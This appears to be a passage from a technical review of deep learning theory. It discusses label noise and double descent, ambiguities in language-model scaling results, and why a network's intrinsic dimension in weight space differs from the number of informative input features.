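None of these studies counts informative features, and a test-error curve alone is not enough to recover the number. An argument from Nakkiran and colleagues shows why. Suppose someone replaced random label errors with errors from a fixed rule too complicated for any network in the experiment to detect. The labels would then be completely predictable in principle, and they might depend on a great many features of the input. But the networks would behave exactly as they did with random errors and produce the same double-descent curve. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore regard label noise as a stand-in for anything in the answer that the model can't express.

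The same ambiguity affects the language-model results. Loss could fall steadily with size because larger models learn rarer features of the text, or because they estimate the common ones more accurately. The benefit of averaging several models has the same two possible explanations. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need data with known features, as in teacher–student experiments, or a reliable way to identify the features a trained model uses.

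Intrinsic dimension, a common measure of a trained network's dimension, is the smallest number of random directions in the space of weights that training needs to explore to reach nearly full performance. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, cite evidence that large networks often have a very low intrinsic dimension, which changes little as they become wider or deeper. They take this as a sign that the underlying task has a simple structure, built from small functions of a few variables each. For such tasks, they prove that a network can learn its features consistently if the number of hidden units grows more slowly than the number of examples, even when it has more weights than examples. In their experiments, such networks matched or beat much wider ones.

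The proof assumes the simple structure, though, and a low intrinsic dimension is only indirect evidence for it. Intrinsic dimension counts directions in weight space, while s counts directions in input space, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose an answer depends on a single weighted sum of 1,000 equally variable inputs, so s is 1. A linear model restricted to a random set of directions captures a share of the signal equal to the number of directions divided by 1,000. It needs about 900 directions to capture 90%, so the intrinsic dimension is about 900 even though the task has one informative feature.
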